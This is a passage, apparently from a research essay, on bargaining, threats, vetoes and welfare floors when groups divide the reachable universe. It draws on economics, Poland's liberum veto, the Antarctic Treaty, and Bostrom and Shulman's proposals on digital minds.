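Ord calls this a problem of "counterfactual trust". Victoria has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not be sure himself. To enforce an ordinary promise, the parties can each leave money with someone neutral and forfeit it if they break the deal. Deposits don't help establish what somebody would have done without a deal. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short agreements between friends, who can trust each other's sincere answers.

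S's supporters can limit the damage by making a small fixed offer and refusing to go beyond it. If safeguards reduced a galaxy's value by 5%, three extra galaxies would be enough compensation, so H's supporters would gain only three by lying. But H's supporters could claim that the reduction was 30%, which would take at least 22 extra galaxies to offset. If S's supporters wrongly took this claim for a bluff and refused, they would get no safeguards.

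Experiments also suggest that private information makes bargaining harder. Early experiments found no large loss of efficiency when players knew only their own payoffs. Later results were mixed, but Medema reports that most were less encouraging, and that in one study negotiations broke down more often.

### Payments that encourage people to start

Paying people to stop doing something can give others a reason to start. According to Medema (2016), the economist Stanislaw Wellisz raised this objection to Coase's argument in 1964, suggesting that people might threaten to set up harmful businesses to collect bribes.

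Coase had already noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment. In his example, a farmer who expects three steers would pay up to $6 a year for the rancher to give up cattle altogether. If the farmer expected four or more, he would pay up to $9, because a fence would cost him $9 a year. Coase argued that such manoeuvres affect how much the farmer pays, but not how many cattle the rancher keeps in the end.

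Economists argued about extortion through the 1960s and 1970s. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, concludes that their positions depended on the assumptions in their models.

Coase's reply is less reassuring for someone who objects to suffering on another group's share of resources. No fence can make suffering in a distant galaxy stop mattering to them, so nothing like the $9 fence limits the payment. The manoeuvres can also be terrible in themselves, because if a group starts simulating torture to show that it is serious, real minds may suffer before anyone reaches an agreement.

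Ord gives the example of a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they thought were doing harm. This is convincing if one group makes all the offers, but if many groups do, one that pays to end the suffering in one galaxy may not care that it has encouraged extortion against the others.

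### Waiting for someone else to pay

Large numbers of objectors can fail to make a trade that all of them want. Suppose a thousand groups object to a cruel simulation, and its owners would stop it in return for one galaxy. Each group would give up a tenth of a galaxy to end it, so together they would give up as many as 100 galaxies. But no group will give up a whole galaxy alone, and each would rather let the others contribute.

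Forethought illustrates the problem with a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets one unit of value. If everyone chooses civilisations, each person gets a thousandth of a unit from every one of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units.

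They would all be a thousand times better off if they cooperated, but each can do even better by cheating. Someone who secretly kept their galaxy for simulations would gain one unit and lose only a thousandth. If everyone reasons like this, they all end up with one unit.

People who care about the same cause could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but then one stubborn or confused person could wreck it. If the contract needed only 90% of them, each person could refuse to sign and hope that enough others would. Forethought's model suggests that such contracts usually fail in populations of thousands or more, unless the gains from cooperation are enormous. People who expected someone to ask them for money might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the cause and nobody would try to include them in the deal.

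Forethought therefore favours taxation by a government that can compel people to contribute. It also recommends sharing power widely, because the gains from cooperation grow with the number of people who take part. But taxpayers might have to fund things some of them dislike. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers and vast nature preserves in space.

Taxation would also change what it means to have a share. A government that could tax every galaxy to pay the owners of the cruel simulation to end it would probably be strong enough to ban it, so the objectors would not need to pay them.

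### Three neighbours and their garbage

With three or more parties, there may be no agreement that everyone has reason to keep. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed this in 1969 with a game about garbage. Each of three neighbours must leave one bag in somebody's yard. Everyone wants as little garbage as possible, and any two neighbours can make a deal.

It seems fair for everyone to keep their own bag. But Ann and Ben could dump theirs on Cara. Cara would dump hers on one of them, and Ann and Ben could split it, leaving each with half a bag instead of a whole one. Cara, who now has two bags, could propose to Ann that they both dump their bags on Ben instead. Ben would dump his on one of them, and Cara could offer to take three-quarters of it. Ann would accept, because she would have only a quarter of a bag, and Ben would then have a reason to make Cara an offer.

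No arrangement is safe from this. Any two neighbours can limit themselves to one bag between them, so a stable agreement would have to leave every pair with at most one bag. Adding up the three pairs counts each neighbour twice, so the whole street could have at most one and a half bags, but there are three.

Real bargainers have similar trouble. Medema describes an experiment in which players often switched from one deal to another when no stable agreement existed, especially when their property rights were unclear. The neighbours could solve their problem with a rule against using another person's yard. That rule wouldn't settle a moral dispute, because there people object to what others do in their own yards.

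### Why threats are worst for views that weigh bads heavily

In a moral trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas in a threat, one side commits itself to making things worse by the other's standards unless it gets what it wants. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, notes that "blackmail" once meant the tribute that English people near the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains to avoid raids. The chieftains were selling an ordinary service if they kept other raiders away, but it was extortion if the farmers were paying the chieftains not to raid them.

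Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Bob either risks the animals suffering or gives up resources he could have used well, and in both cases he will probably think the world would have been better if he had never met her.

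Views that weigh bads heavily are the most vulnerable to threats, because carrying out a threat against them takes few resources and does great damage by their standards. Suppose a unit of resources can produce 100 times as much disvalue as value on some view. Using just 1% of resources to carry out threats against that view would cancel all the good that the other 99% could do. People who hold the correct moral view may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

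Cooperation can add to the danger, because a group that can act together to fund what its members value is also a better target for threats involving something they all dislike. Forethought doubts that this would leave most groups worse off overall. But groups mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes would face the extra risk and get less of the benefit of cooperating.

The table shows whether Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly-great future, one with more than half the value of the best feasible future. The middle column assumes that people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats.

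| Type of view | If people carry out threats | If threats can be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded value, goods and bads combined first, bads not much weightier | Likely | More hopeful |
| Bounded value, goods and bads combined first, bads much weightier | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Bounded value, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | More hopeful |
| Unbounded value, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is resource-compatible with others | Unlikely |
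| Unbounded value, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats would be good according to most of these views, so Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent them, even if doing so has some downsides. It says it has not studied threats in much depth. Researchers have published little about them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

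### Refusing, deflecting and outlawing threats

A group could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. Making a threat would then gain nothing for anyone who knew about the policy and believed it. But some people might not believe it, or might have committed to a threat before hearing of it. If they carried out the threat, the policy would be worst for the people who most wanted to avoid the outcome.

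Threats can also be hard to tell apart from ordinary offers of trade. When H's supporters ask to be compensated for installing safeguards, they are offering a trade if they really dislike safeguards, but making a threat if they would have installed them anyway. A group that refused all such requests would lose the honest trades, while accepting them all would reward liars.

Tobias Baumann discussed another idea, surrogate goals, for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2018. Someone worried about threats deliberately adopts an extra goal, such as preventing the existence of metal spheres of one exact size. They come to care about this so much that threatening to make spheres works as well on them as threatening what they originally cared about. If the extorter carries out the threat, the result is useless spheres instead of suffering minds.

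For this to work, the other side must believe that the person really cares about spheres. Most people would struggle to acquire such a concern, although the designers of an artificial mind might be able to build it in. Someone who suspected a trick could ignore the spheres and threaten what the person originally cared about. If the trick worked too well, threats might become more common because people would be less reluctant to make them.

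The groups could also outlaw threats before they separated. Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. Groups that expected to gain from threatening others would have little reason to accept it.

Such a law would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, which legal scholars have found difficult. An employee may threaten to resign unless she gets a raise, and a customer may threaten to shop elsewhere. The clearest cases are threats to do something already illegal, such as burning down a house. But if groups may do whatever they like on their own shares, mistreating minds there is legal. A law against threatening illegal acts would not cover threats to mistreat them unless the groups had first agreed to ban the mistreatment.

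## Vetoes and unanimity rules for irreversible choices

If every party had a veto over settling galaxies, meaning the power to block settlement even when others favour it, people who object to what happens on other shares would have less need to offer something in return for changes. In the example with 100 galaxies, all of them would stay empty, because S scores 0 if nothing is settled and −1 even if settlement has full safeguards. S's supporters would therefore avoid a loss of 1, while H's supporters would score 0 instead of the 95 they could otherwise have had.

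H's supporters could still get S's consent by offering to reduce suffering elsewhere, for example among wild animals on Earth. Suppose they give up one unit of their own value for each unit of suffering they relieve. S's supporters would accept anything above 1 unit of relief, and H's supporters would still gain from relieving anything below 95. The Nash solution is halfway between, at 48, which leaves each side with a score of 47. When each group could use its own 50 galaxies, S's supporters had to hand over all of theirs just to get a score of −1.

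A veto matters even more to strict preservationists, whom no safeguards would satisfy. It lets them keep every galaxy empty without owning any, whereas a split would be a net loss by their values unless they controlled everything.

### The case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic argument for unanimity in an 1896 essay on taxation. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he writes that it would seem "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for something opposed to their interests. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains how his remedy, requiring everyone to approve a public project, lets each person make sure that its benefits to them match what they pay in tax. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, he later settled for a majority of three-quarters or seven-eighths, accepting that some people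 would pay for things they opposed.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, turned this compromise into a general theory. They ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts, and consider two kinds of cost to each member:

- External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that go against them. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity.
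- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise as more people have to agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity.

The best rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Suppose *k* of ten groups must agree. If external costs are 100 − 10*k* and decision costs are *k*², the sum is lowest when *k* is 5. If the possible harm doubles, so that external costs are 200 − 20*k*, the best rule is unanimity.

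A sensible answer has to account for both costs. Buchanan and Tullock say that unanimity would always be best if there were no decision costs (*The Rule of Unanimity*), and that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered (*The Costs of Decision-Making*).

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise so steeply near unanimity because the others come to need each person's consent. If a group needs only six votes out of ten and one member makes outrageous demands, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all ten, they have no alternative, and the most stubborn member gets the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock therefore favour near-unanimity only where a decision could severely harm people, especially by taking away established rights.

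Their theory assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. They admit that it has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which is clearly dominant. H's and S's supporters already know which side they will be on, so they would probably disagree about the rule too.

### When doing nothing is also a loss

A unanimity rule treats unwanted action as worse than unwanted inaction. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked what happens if the two are equally bad. He imagined a committee whose members vote independently and are as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance of being on the losing side. In such a committee of five, members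 get their way about 69% of the time under majority rule and 53% under unanimity.

Rae deliberately left out how strongly people feel, but his model shows how much this matters. If a member of the committee of five thinks that unwanted action is worse than unwanted inaction, the best rule for that member depends on how much worse it is:

| Unwanted action compared with unwanted inaction | Votes that should be needed |
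|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 times as bad | 3 |
| 1.5 to 4 times as bad | 4 |
| More than 4 times as bad | 5 |

Conversely, someone who thinks inaction is more than four times as bad should want any single member to be able to approve a proposal. A total utilitarian who regards an empty galaxy as a terrible waste might prefer that rule for decisions about settling space.

Goodin and List argue in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003) that a rule requiring more than a simple majority needs two justifications, one for favouring the default and one for how strongly it does so. Most people accept a presumption of innocence as the default in criminal trials, but it is harder to find a default for galaxies that both sides would accept. If nobody could leave a galaxy empty without everyone's consent, H's supporters would have the veto, and S's supporters would have to trade for permission to leave their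 own galaxies empty.

Requiring the same large majority for every option would avoid this bias. But then there may be no decision, which would leave the galaxy empty. Goodin and List prove that no voting rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options equally and always produce a winner when one option has more votes.

### Choices that nobody can undo

One reason to leave the galaxy empty is that people can settle it later but may be unable to remove a civilisation once it is there. Suppose a society thinks settlement has an even chance of being worth +10 or −8, depending on whether the minds it creates turn out to suffer. Settling now has an expected value of 1. If the society could first find out whether the minds would suffer, and settle only if they would not, the expected value would be 5, minus any value lost by waiting.

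Economists call the extra 4 quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Waiting has this value only if there is something to learn. Research might show whether a program can suffer, but it probably wouldn't change the mind of a preservationist who already knows that settlers would dismantle planets.

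Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, applied similar reasoning to voting. In their model, voters know whether an irreversible project would benefit them now, but not whether it would benefit them later. If they have to decide immediately, simple majority is the best rule. If they can postpone the decision, the best requirement is between about 64% and two-thirds, well short of unanimity, assuming that each voter has an even chance of gaining and that good and bad projects are equally common. Messner and Polborn also found that the option to wait, which could not hurt someone deciding alone, can leave a society worse off because a voter can't stop the others from postponing a good project or approving a bad one later.

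Delay can also cause irreversible losses. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) supports paying for the option to prevent an irreversible harm later, but warns that sometimes every choice involves such harms and that regulation can itself cause them. Ord calculates that, because space is expanding, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is only one part in 5 billion of what we can reach now, and waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%. After 150 billion years, however, we could reach only the 55 galaxies of our local group.

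A total utilitarian could therefore accept a thousand-year wait to find out which minds can suffer, since even a tiny improvement in how space settlement goes would outweigh the loss of the galaxies that become unreachable in the meantime. A permanent veto would forfeit almost all the value a total utilitarian sees in settlement. Quasi-option value, the value of what can be learned by delaying an irreversible choice, supports the wait but not the permanent veto, because information has no value to people who will never be allowed to act on it.

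### Poland's liberum veto

The best-known absolute veto was the liberum veto, or "free veto", of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any deputy in its parliament, the diet, could end the session and cancel everything it had already passed by calling out "I do not allow it". The principle was that all nobles were equal, so none should have to live under a law he had rejected. Historians usually credit the first use of the veto to the deputy Władysław Siciński in 1652.

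About 150 diets met between 1573 and 1763, and about a third of them passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one diet passed any laws. Foreign governments could cheaply keep the country weak, since they only had to bribe one deputy.

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, an emergency association whose diet decided by majority vote. The diet of 1788–1792 met as a confederation and abolished the veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

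Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline, although the country also had powerful neighbours and great noble families who put their own interests first. The veto was unusually destructive because a single objection to one law cancelled all of the session's work. It also gave deputies no reason to say truthfully how much a law would hurt anyone. If every group in space had a similar veto, anyone who wanted to stop all settlement would only have to bribe or persuade the most easily swayed group.

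### Antarctica's consensus rule

Vetoes have worked much better in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside the territorial claims of seven countries and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. The countries that do substantial research there, now 29, make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty countries agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict conditions. Australia and France decided the next year not to ratify it, and it could not take effect without them. In 1991 the countries adopted the Madrid Protocol instead, which bans all activity relating to minerals except scientific research and came into force in January 1998.

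People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but it has no expiry date. For its first 50 years, changing the protocol requires the agreement of every country with a vote. After that, any of these countries can call a conference to review it, and the rules for changing it are slightly looser:

- A majority of the parties must support the change, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991.
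- Three-quarters of the countries that now have a vote must ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
- The mining ban stays in place unless a binding set of rules on mining is in force.

Each of the 26 countries therefore keeps a veto after 2048. But if the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years, any country can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. This gives the majority some leverage, since a country that objects may prefer regulated mining to seeing others leave and mine without rules.

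Australia and France could block the mining convention without anyone losing much, because nobody was mining in Antarctica and it was doubtful that mining there would be profitable. H's supporters want the galaxies far more than any government wanted Antarctic minerals, so they would have much more reason to leave the agreement.

Requiring consensus has also obstructed conservation. A separate commission regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, where fishing is allowed unless its members agree to restrict it. In 2016 they created a huge marine reserve in the Ross Sea, but Russia and China blocked proposals for other reserves for years. A veto preserves the default, so it protects fishing at sea but protects the environment on land, where the default is a ban on mining.

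### Honest mistakes

Vetoes can cause trouble even if nobody is selfish or dishonest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each go ahead with a project alone. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a bad project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. As the group grows, its most optimistic member is more likely to be badly wrong. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm.

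A veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who can return from the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

The table applies their model to five groups judging whether to settle a galaxy. The true value of settlement is either +1 or −1, and each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each group has about a 16% chance of getting the answer wrong.

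| Objections needed to block settlement | Chance of blocking a good settlement | Chance of allowing a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If good and bad settlements are equally common, letting any single group block settlement is the best of these rules only when allowing a bad settlement is more than about 150 times as bad as blocking a good one. On some suffering-focused views, it would be. With 100 groups instead of five, a single-group veto would block almost every good settlement.

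Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies without claiming that any is always best. For example, the group could hold a majority vote, or people with a veto could imagine that everyone else supports the project, since only then does their objection make a difference. If 99 other well-informed groups think a settlement is safe, the one that disagrees should suspect that it has made a mistake.

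This advice suits disputes about facts, such as whether a program can suffer, but is much less useful when groups disagree about values. S's supporters can agree with everyone else about how much suffering a settlement will contain and still object, because they give that suffering more weight. Being outnumbered is then weaker evidence that they are mistaken than it would be in a factual dispute, and a majority vote would simply impose the other groups' values.

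### Making vetoes harder to abuse

A rule that gave more power to people who felt more strongly would encourage everyone to exaggerate. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) compares rules that treat all voters alike and give them no reason to lie, whatever the others do. Majority rule is often the best of these, even though it ignores how strongly people feel. But other rules can be better for everyone when people's preferences are correlated, as they would be in groups that share a moral view.

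An absolute veto does not discourage exaggeration. In the deal where H's supporters relieve 48 units of suffering elsewhere, S's true loss from each galaxy with safeguards is 0.01. If S's supporters could convince everyone that it was 0.5, the Nash solution would rise to 72.5 units. They would gain 24.5 by lying, all of it at H's expense.

If a veto only delayed a decision, a false alarm would do less damage. Since 1949 the British House of Lords has been able to delay most bills for about a year but not block them. A hundred-year delay in settling space would lose about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, and would give researchers time to investigate the objector's claim. Objectors would need new evidence to renew the delay, because otherwise they could keep renewing it forever. But a delay wouldn't help people with a sincere, permanent objection, because settlement would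 eventually go ahead.

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019) examines another form of delay, requiring majorities in two consecutive votes before an irreversible step. This makes it harder for a temporary majority to make a permanent decision, but it can delay a worthwhile change. Moldovanu and Rosar suggest requiring a minimum margin for a final decision either way and repeating the vote if neither side reaches it. Under this rule, a narrow majority could not irreversibly settle a galaxy or permanently close it to settlement.

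Each group could instead get a fixed number of vetoes. In American jury trials, lawyers can reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. A group that uses a veto on a minor complaint won't have it for a serious one, so each group has a reason to rank its objections honestly. But opponents could propose things they didn't want, just to make the group use up its vetoes. And if S's supporters had ten vetoes, each covering one galaxy, they could keep only ten of the 100 empty.

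If groups could sell their vetoes, their sales would show which objections mattered less to them than the price. But groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections to get a better offer, or to object to things they didn't mind at all. People with sacred values would probably refuse to sell at any price, and the offer might enrage them. Some buyers may also want to use a veto rather than remove it, as did those who bribed deputies in Poland.

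A veto could also require a minimum number of objectors. Buchanan and Tullock mention the "20 per cent protest rule" in American planning law. Typically, if the owners of a fifth of the nearby land object to a change in how someone may use a plot, the council can approve the change only by a three-quarters vote. One liar can't trigger such a rule, and in the table, requiring a second objection cuts the chance of wrongly blocking a good settlement from 58% to 18%. Requiring more objectors is less effective if they all rely on the same mistaken source, and it leaves very small groups unprotected.

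Raising the required majority can give objectors more weight than it appears to. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies large elections where voting is voluntary and takes some effort. People who care more are more likely to vote, so the result under majority rule reflects how strongly people feel. A two-thirds rule in effect gives objectors' preferences four times as much weight as supporters'.

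Finally, groups could limit vetoes to a list of serious harms, such as creating minds that live in agony. Catholics and Protestants in the Holy Roman Empire had a protection of this kind after 1648, when they voted separately on religious questions. An objector would have to show that a project would cause a harm on the list, not just call it a catastrophe. But the groups would again have to settle who decides whether the simulated soldiers can suffer. They would also have to agree on the list, and preservationists would want it to include dismantling planets.

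Combining a list with a delay seems the most promising approach for disputes about facts. Any group with reasonable evidence of a listed harm could stop a project for a fixed period while independent researchers investigated, and the project could resume only if the researchers found adequate safeguards. This would protect S's supporters against much of what they fear without giving them control of every galaxy. It would do little for strict preservationists, whom only an absolute veto could fully protect.

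### Limits that apply without an objector

A veto works only if somebody uses it, so if every group with a veto enjoyed the simulated wars, nobody would stop them. Nozick's side constraints, by contrast, apply whether or not anyone objects. On his view, rights limit what people may do to each other, so it would be wrong to torture someone even if every neighbour approved. The person who holds the right can waive it, but the neighbours can't waive or sell it for them.

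A side constraint also does not become stronger when more people complain or describe the harm more dramatically, which removes one incentive to exaggerate. People could still exaggerate the evidence that someone had broken a constraint, and a constraint would have to be enforced somehow to protect anyone in practice.

Nozick distinguishes respecting rights from trying to minimise violations of them. Someone who accepts a side constraint against torture may not torture one person to stop others from torturing five. S's supporters want as little suffering as possible, whoever causes it, so side constraints would not give them everything they want. But these constraints would rule out some deals that Nash's rule might recommend, such as allowing torture in one galaxy in return for safeguards in all the others.

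Side constraints have more trouble with risk. Even with excellent safeguards, a civilisation that creates trillions of minds will almost certainly create some that suffer. A constraint against taking any such risk would forbid all settlement, as S's veto would, and would also forbid people to have children. A workable constraint needs a limit on acceptable risk and a rule for what creators owe to a mind whose life goes badly. Nozick also declined to say whether people may break a side constraint to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", which is the most important question for someone who sees another group's galaxies that way.

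## A guaranteed minimum of welfare for every created mind

Each group would keep its share and run it as it liked, except that no mind in any share could fall below a set level of wellbeing. This welfare floor would protect minds even if no outsider objected to how their makers treated them.

### What a floor would cost

In the example with 100 galaxies, suppose the floor requires the safeguards that H's supporters would otherwise install only in exchange for more galaxies. H's supporters then settle their own 50 with safeguards, and S's supporters leave the other 50 empty. H scores 47.5 instead of 50, and S scores −0.5 instead of −50. S's supporters don't have to offer anything in return. If H's supporters owned all 100 galaxies, the floor would still reduce S's loss from 100 to 1, even though S's supporters would have nothing to bargain with.

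H's supporters would do better by trading the safeguards for concessions, since the Nash solution gives them 95. Groups that expect something in return for treating their minds decently therefore have a reason to resist a guaranteed minimum. But they might also want one for their own protection, because if mistreatment were banned everywhere, a law against threats could cover threats to torture minds.

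How much people would have to give up to guarantee this minimum depends mainly on how high it is set. Few people who want to fill galaxies want misery for its own sake, so a ban on extreme suffering would require little of most of them beyond accepting inspections. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that it may be feasible to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering.

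A high welfare floor could be far worse for total utilitarians than a low one. Suppose a galaxy can support either 1 trillion minds at +50 each or 20 trillion at +5 each, for totals of 50 trillion and 100 trillion. A floor at zero allows both populations. A floor at +10 rules out the larger one, which halves the galaxy's maximum value on the total view.

Some groups would have to give up a lot even if the guaranteed minimum were low. Deep ecologists could not fill a planet with wild animals living as they do on Earth. The owners of the medieval war simulation could keep their battles only if nobody in them suffered. Bostrom and Shulman think well-off digital actors could play characters in pain, as human actors do. They make an exception for "method acting" in which the actor's mind contains a model of the character and that model itself suffers.

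A welfare floor, however high, would not address the objections of strict preservationists, anti-natalists or believers who consider artificial minds blasphemous, because they would still object if every mind were happy. Nor would it address the concerns of total utilitarians who regret the empty galaxies, because a floor doesn't require anyone to create minds.

### Whole lives, moments or extreme suffering

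The table compares three possible floors, using the scale from −100 to +100.

| Life | Average of at least 0 over the whole life | No moment below 0 | No moment below −90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century at −20 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A week at −100, then 40 years at +80 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 80 years averaging +50, with some grief and toothache at −40 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

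Forbidding every moment below zero would rule out almost any human life. Combining the other two floors would forbid the first two lives and allow the third, which seems reasonable. A ban on extreme suffering alone would be the easiest to agree on, though it would still allow a century at −20. People who believe in a lexical threshold would get what matters most to them, and total utilitarians would give up very little.

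A minimum for average welfare over a whole life is also hard to enforce. Nobody knows the average until the life ends, so an inspector has to rely on forecasts or intervene too late. Makers could cheat by joining a miserable mind's memories to a blissful mind's and calling the result one life. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of an AI might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property. Letting copies share a welfare average would be dangerous, because makers could then torture one copy and still meet the minimum if a thousand others were happy.

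### Which minds would count

Groups would have to decide which systems to protect without knowing which ones can feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that very simple systems are conscious to some degree. They doubt those readings and think significant consciousness requires significant computation. A guaranteed minimum could therefore leave out very small programs.

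Behaviour is not a reliable test of whether an artificial agent feels pain. Bostrom and Shulman describe a learning agent with a virtual body that cradles an injured limb and looks for virtual painkillers. Such an agent could meet the behavioural criteria that researchers use to identify pain in animals and still lack some internal feature that pain requires. But if researchers discount behaviour altogether, they lose much of their evidence that animals feel pain.

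Bostrom and Shulman also propose two principles against discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A group that accepted this could not exclude minds from the guaranteed minimum just because they ran on silicon or because it had built them for a purpose, but it could still exclude them by denying that they had any conscious experience.

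A society can give partial weight to the objection that simulated soldiers may be suffering, but a guaranteed minimum either covers a system or doesn't, so it needs a cut-off based on the chance that the system can suffer. If the minimum only banned extreme suffering, a society might have enough resources to cover every system with even a 1% chance of being able to suffer. A higher minimum with the same cut-off could use enormous resources on programs that felt nothing. Any cut-off would give makers a reason to design systems that fell just below it.

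### Bans on torture and slavery

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) include a limited welfare floor in a scenario they recommend but don't predict. The United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040, and humanity then divides the reachable universe. According to commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, each person gets a claim to roughly a ten-billionth of it, which they may sell, and the rules everywhere include bans on slavery and torture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the team moved its plans for space out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find auctions of galaxies too weird.

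The scenario's supplement on space governance concedes that advanced AI might have to think hard about what these bans should cover. Its open questions include what counts as a "negatively-valenced" experience, meaning one that feels bad, and whether there are mitigating factors, such as a bad experience being necessary for a strongly positive life.

A human child may need a painful operation to live, and that need is a good excuse for causing the pain. Need is a much weaker excuse for people who design minds from scratch, since they could usually make a different mind that didn't need the pain. If the guaranteed minimum made an exception for pain that a particular mind could not have existed without, designers could excuse almost any suffering by building the need for it into the mind.

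A ban on torture also seems to cover only suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes this from suffering that arises as a by-product or through natural processes. An indifferent owner whose software was in agony, or a settler who released wild animals on a new planet, might not be torturing anyone. A minimum defined by how minds feel would cover all three kinds of suffering.

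One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* said that such bans were nowhere near sufficient, and that giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists would lose an enormous amount of value even if the bans worked. Another replied that people used to fight constantly over religion and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals. The second commenter admitted that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Critics worried that believers would tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. A welfare floor would not protect a permanently indoctrinated population, because its members might be cheerful.

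Another objection was that any AI able to define torture could probably answer most other moral questions soon afterwards, so the negotiators should wait for those answers before dividing anything. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, and said the specific rules were meant to make the story concrete. The author also accepted that giving AI this kind of philosophical competence might be very difficult. If the AI misunderstood suffering, a universal rule would apply its mistake to every share.

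### Consent and a way out

Consent might also seem to excuse a bad episode. Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. But they don't think consent is a reliable safeguard, even for an AI as capable as a human adult. If employers wanted very compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also say we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

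A guaranteed minimum could still allow a mind to choose an unpleasant experience, such as the strain of mountaineering or running a marathon, if it could stop at any time and nobody had designed it to make that choice. Being able to stop matters more than the earlier agreement, since someone who accepts an hour of pain may change their mind after a minute. Suffering bad enough to prevent a mind from asking to stop would need an automatic limit.

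A right to end one's existence would give minds a last resort if every other protection failed. If many minds in a galaxy used the right, inspectors would also have reason to investigate. But makers could remove the wish to die, or restore a mind from a backup after it had ended its life. Restoring it without permission would have to count as a violation.

Some religious groups would refuse to allow anything like suicide on their shares. Pausing might be an acceptable substitute, since a paused mind feels nothing and others could restart it on terms it had set in advance. Neither a right to die nor a right to be paused would help minds that can't understand the choice, such as most animals, so these rights could supplement a guaranteed minimum but not replace it.

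Bostrom and Shulman would go well beyond banning torture. They want society to regulate AI reproduction so that nobody creates minds that would lack "adequately good lives", whether because of how they are treated or how they are built. That minimum could be high, but the phrase doesn't specify how high. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes their propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that don't fit its categories. In the discussion of that comment, one of the two philosophers explained that the propositions were a working outline from "the wreckage of an abandoned book project".

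### An enforcer on every probe

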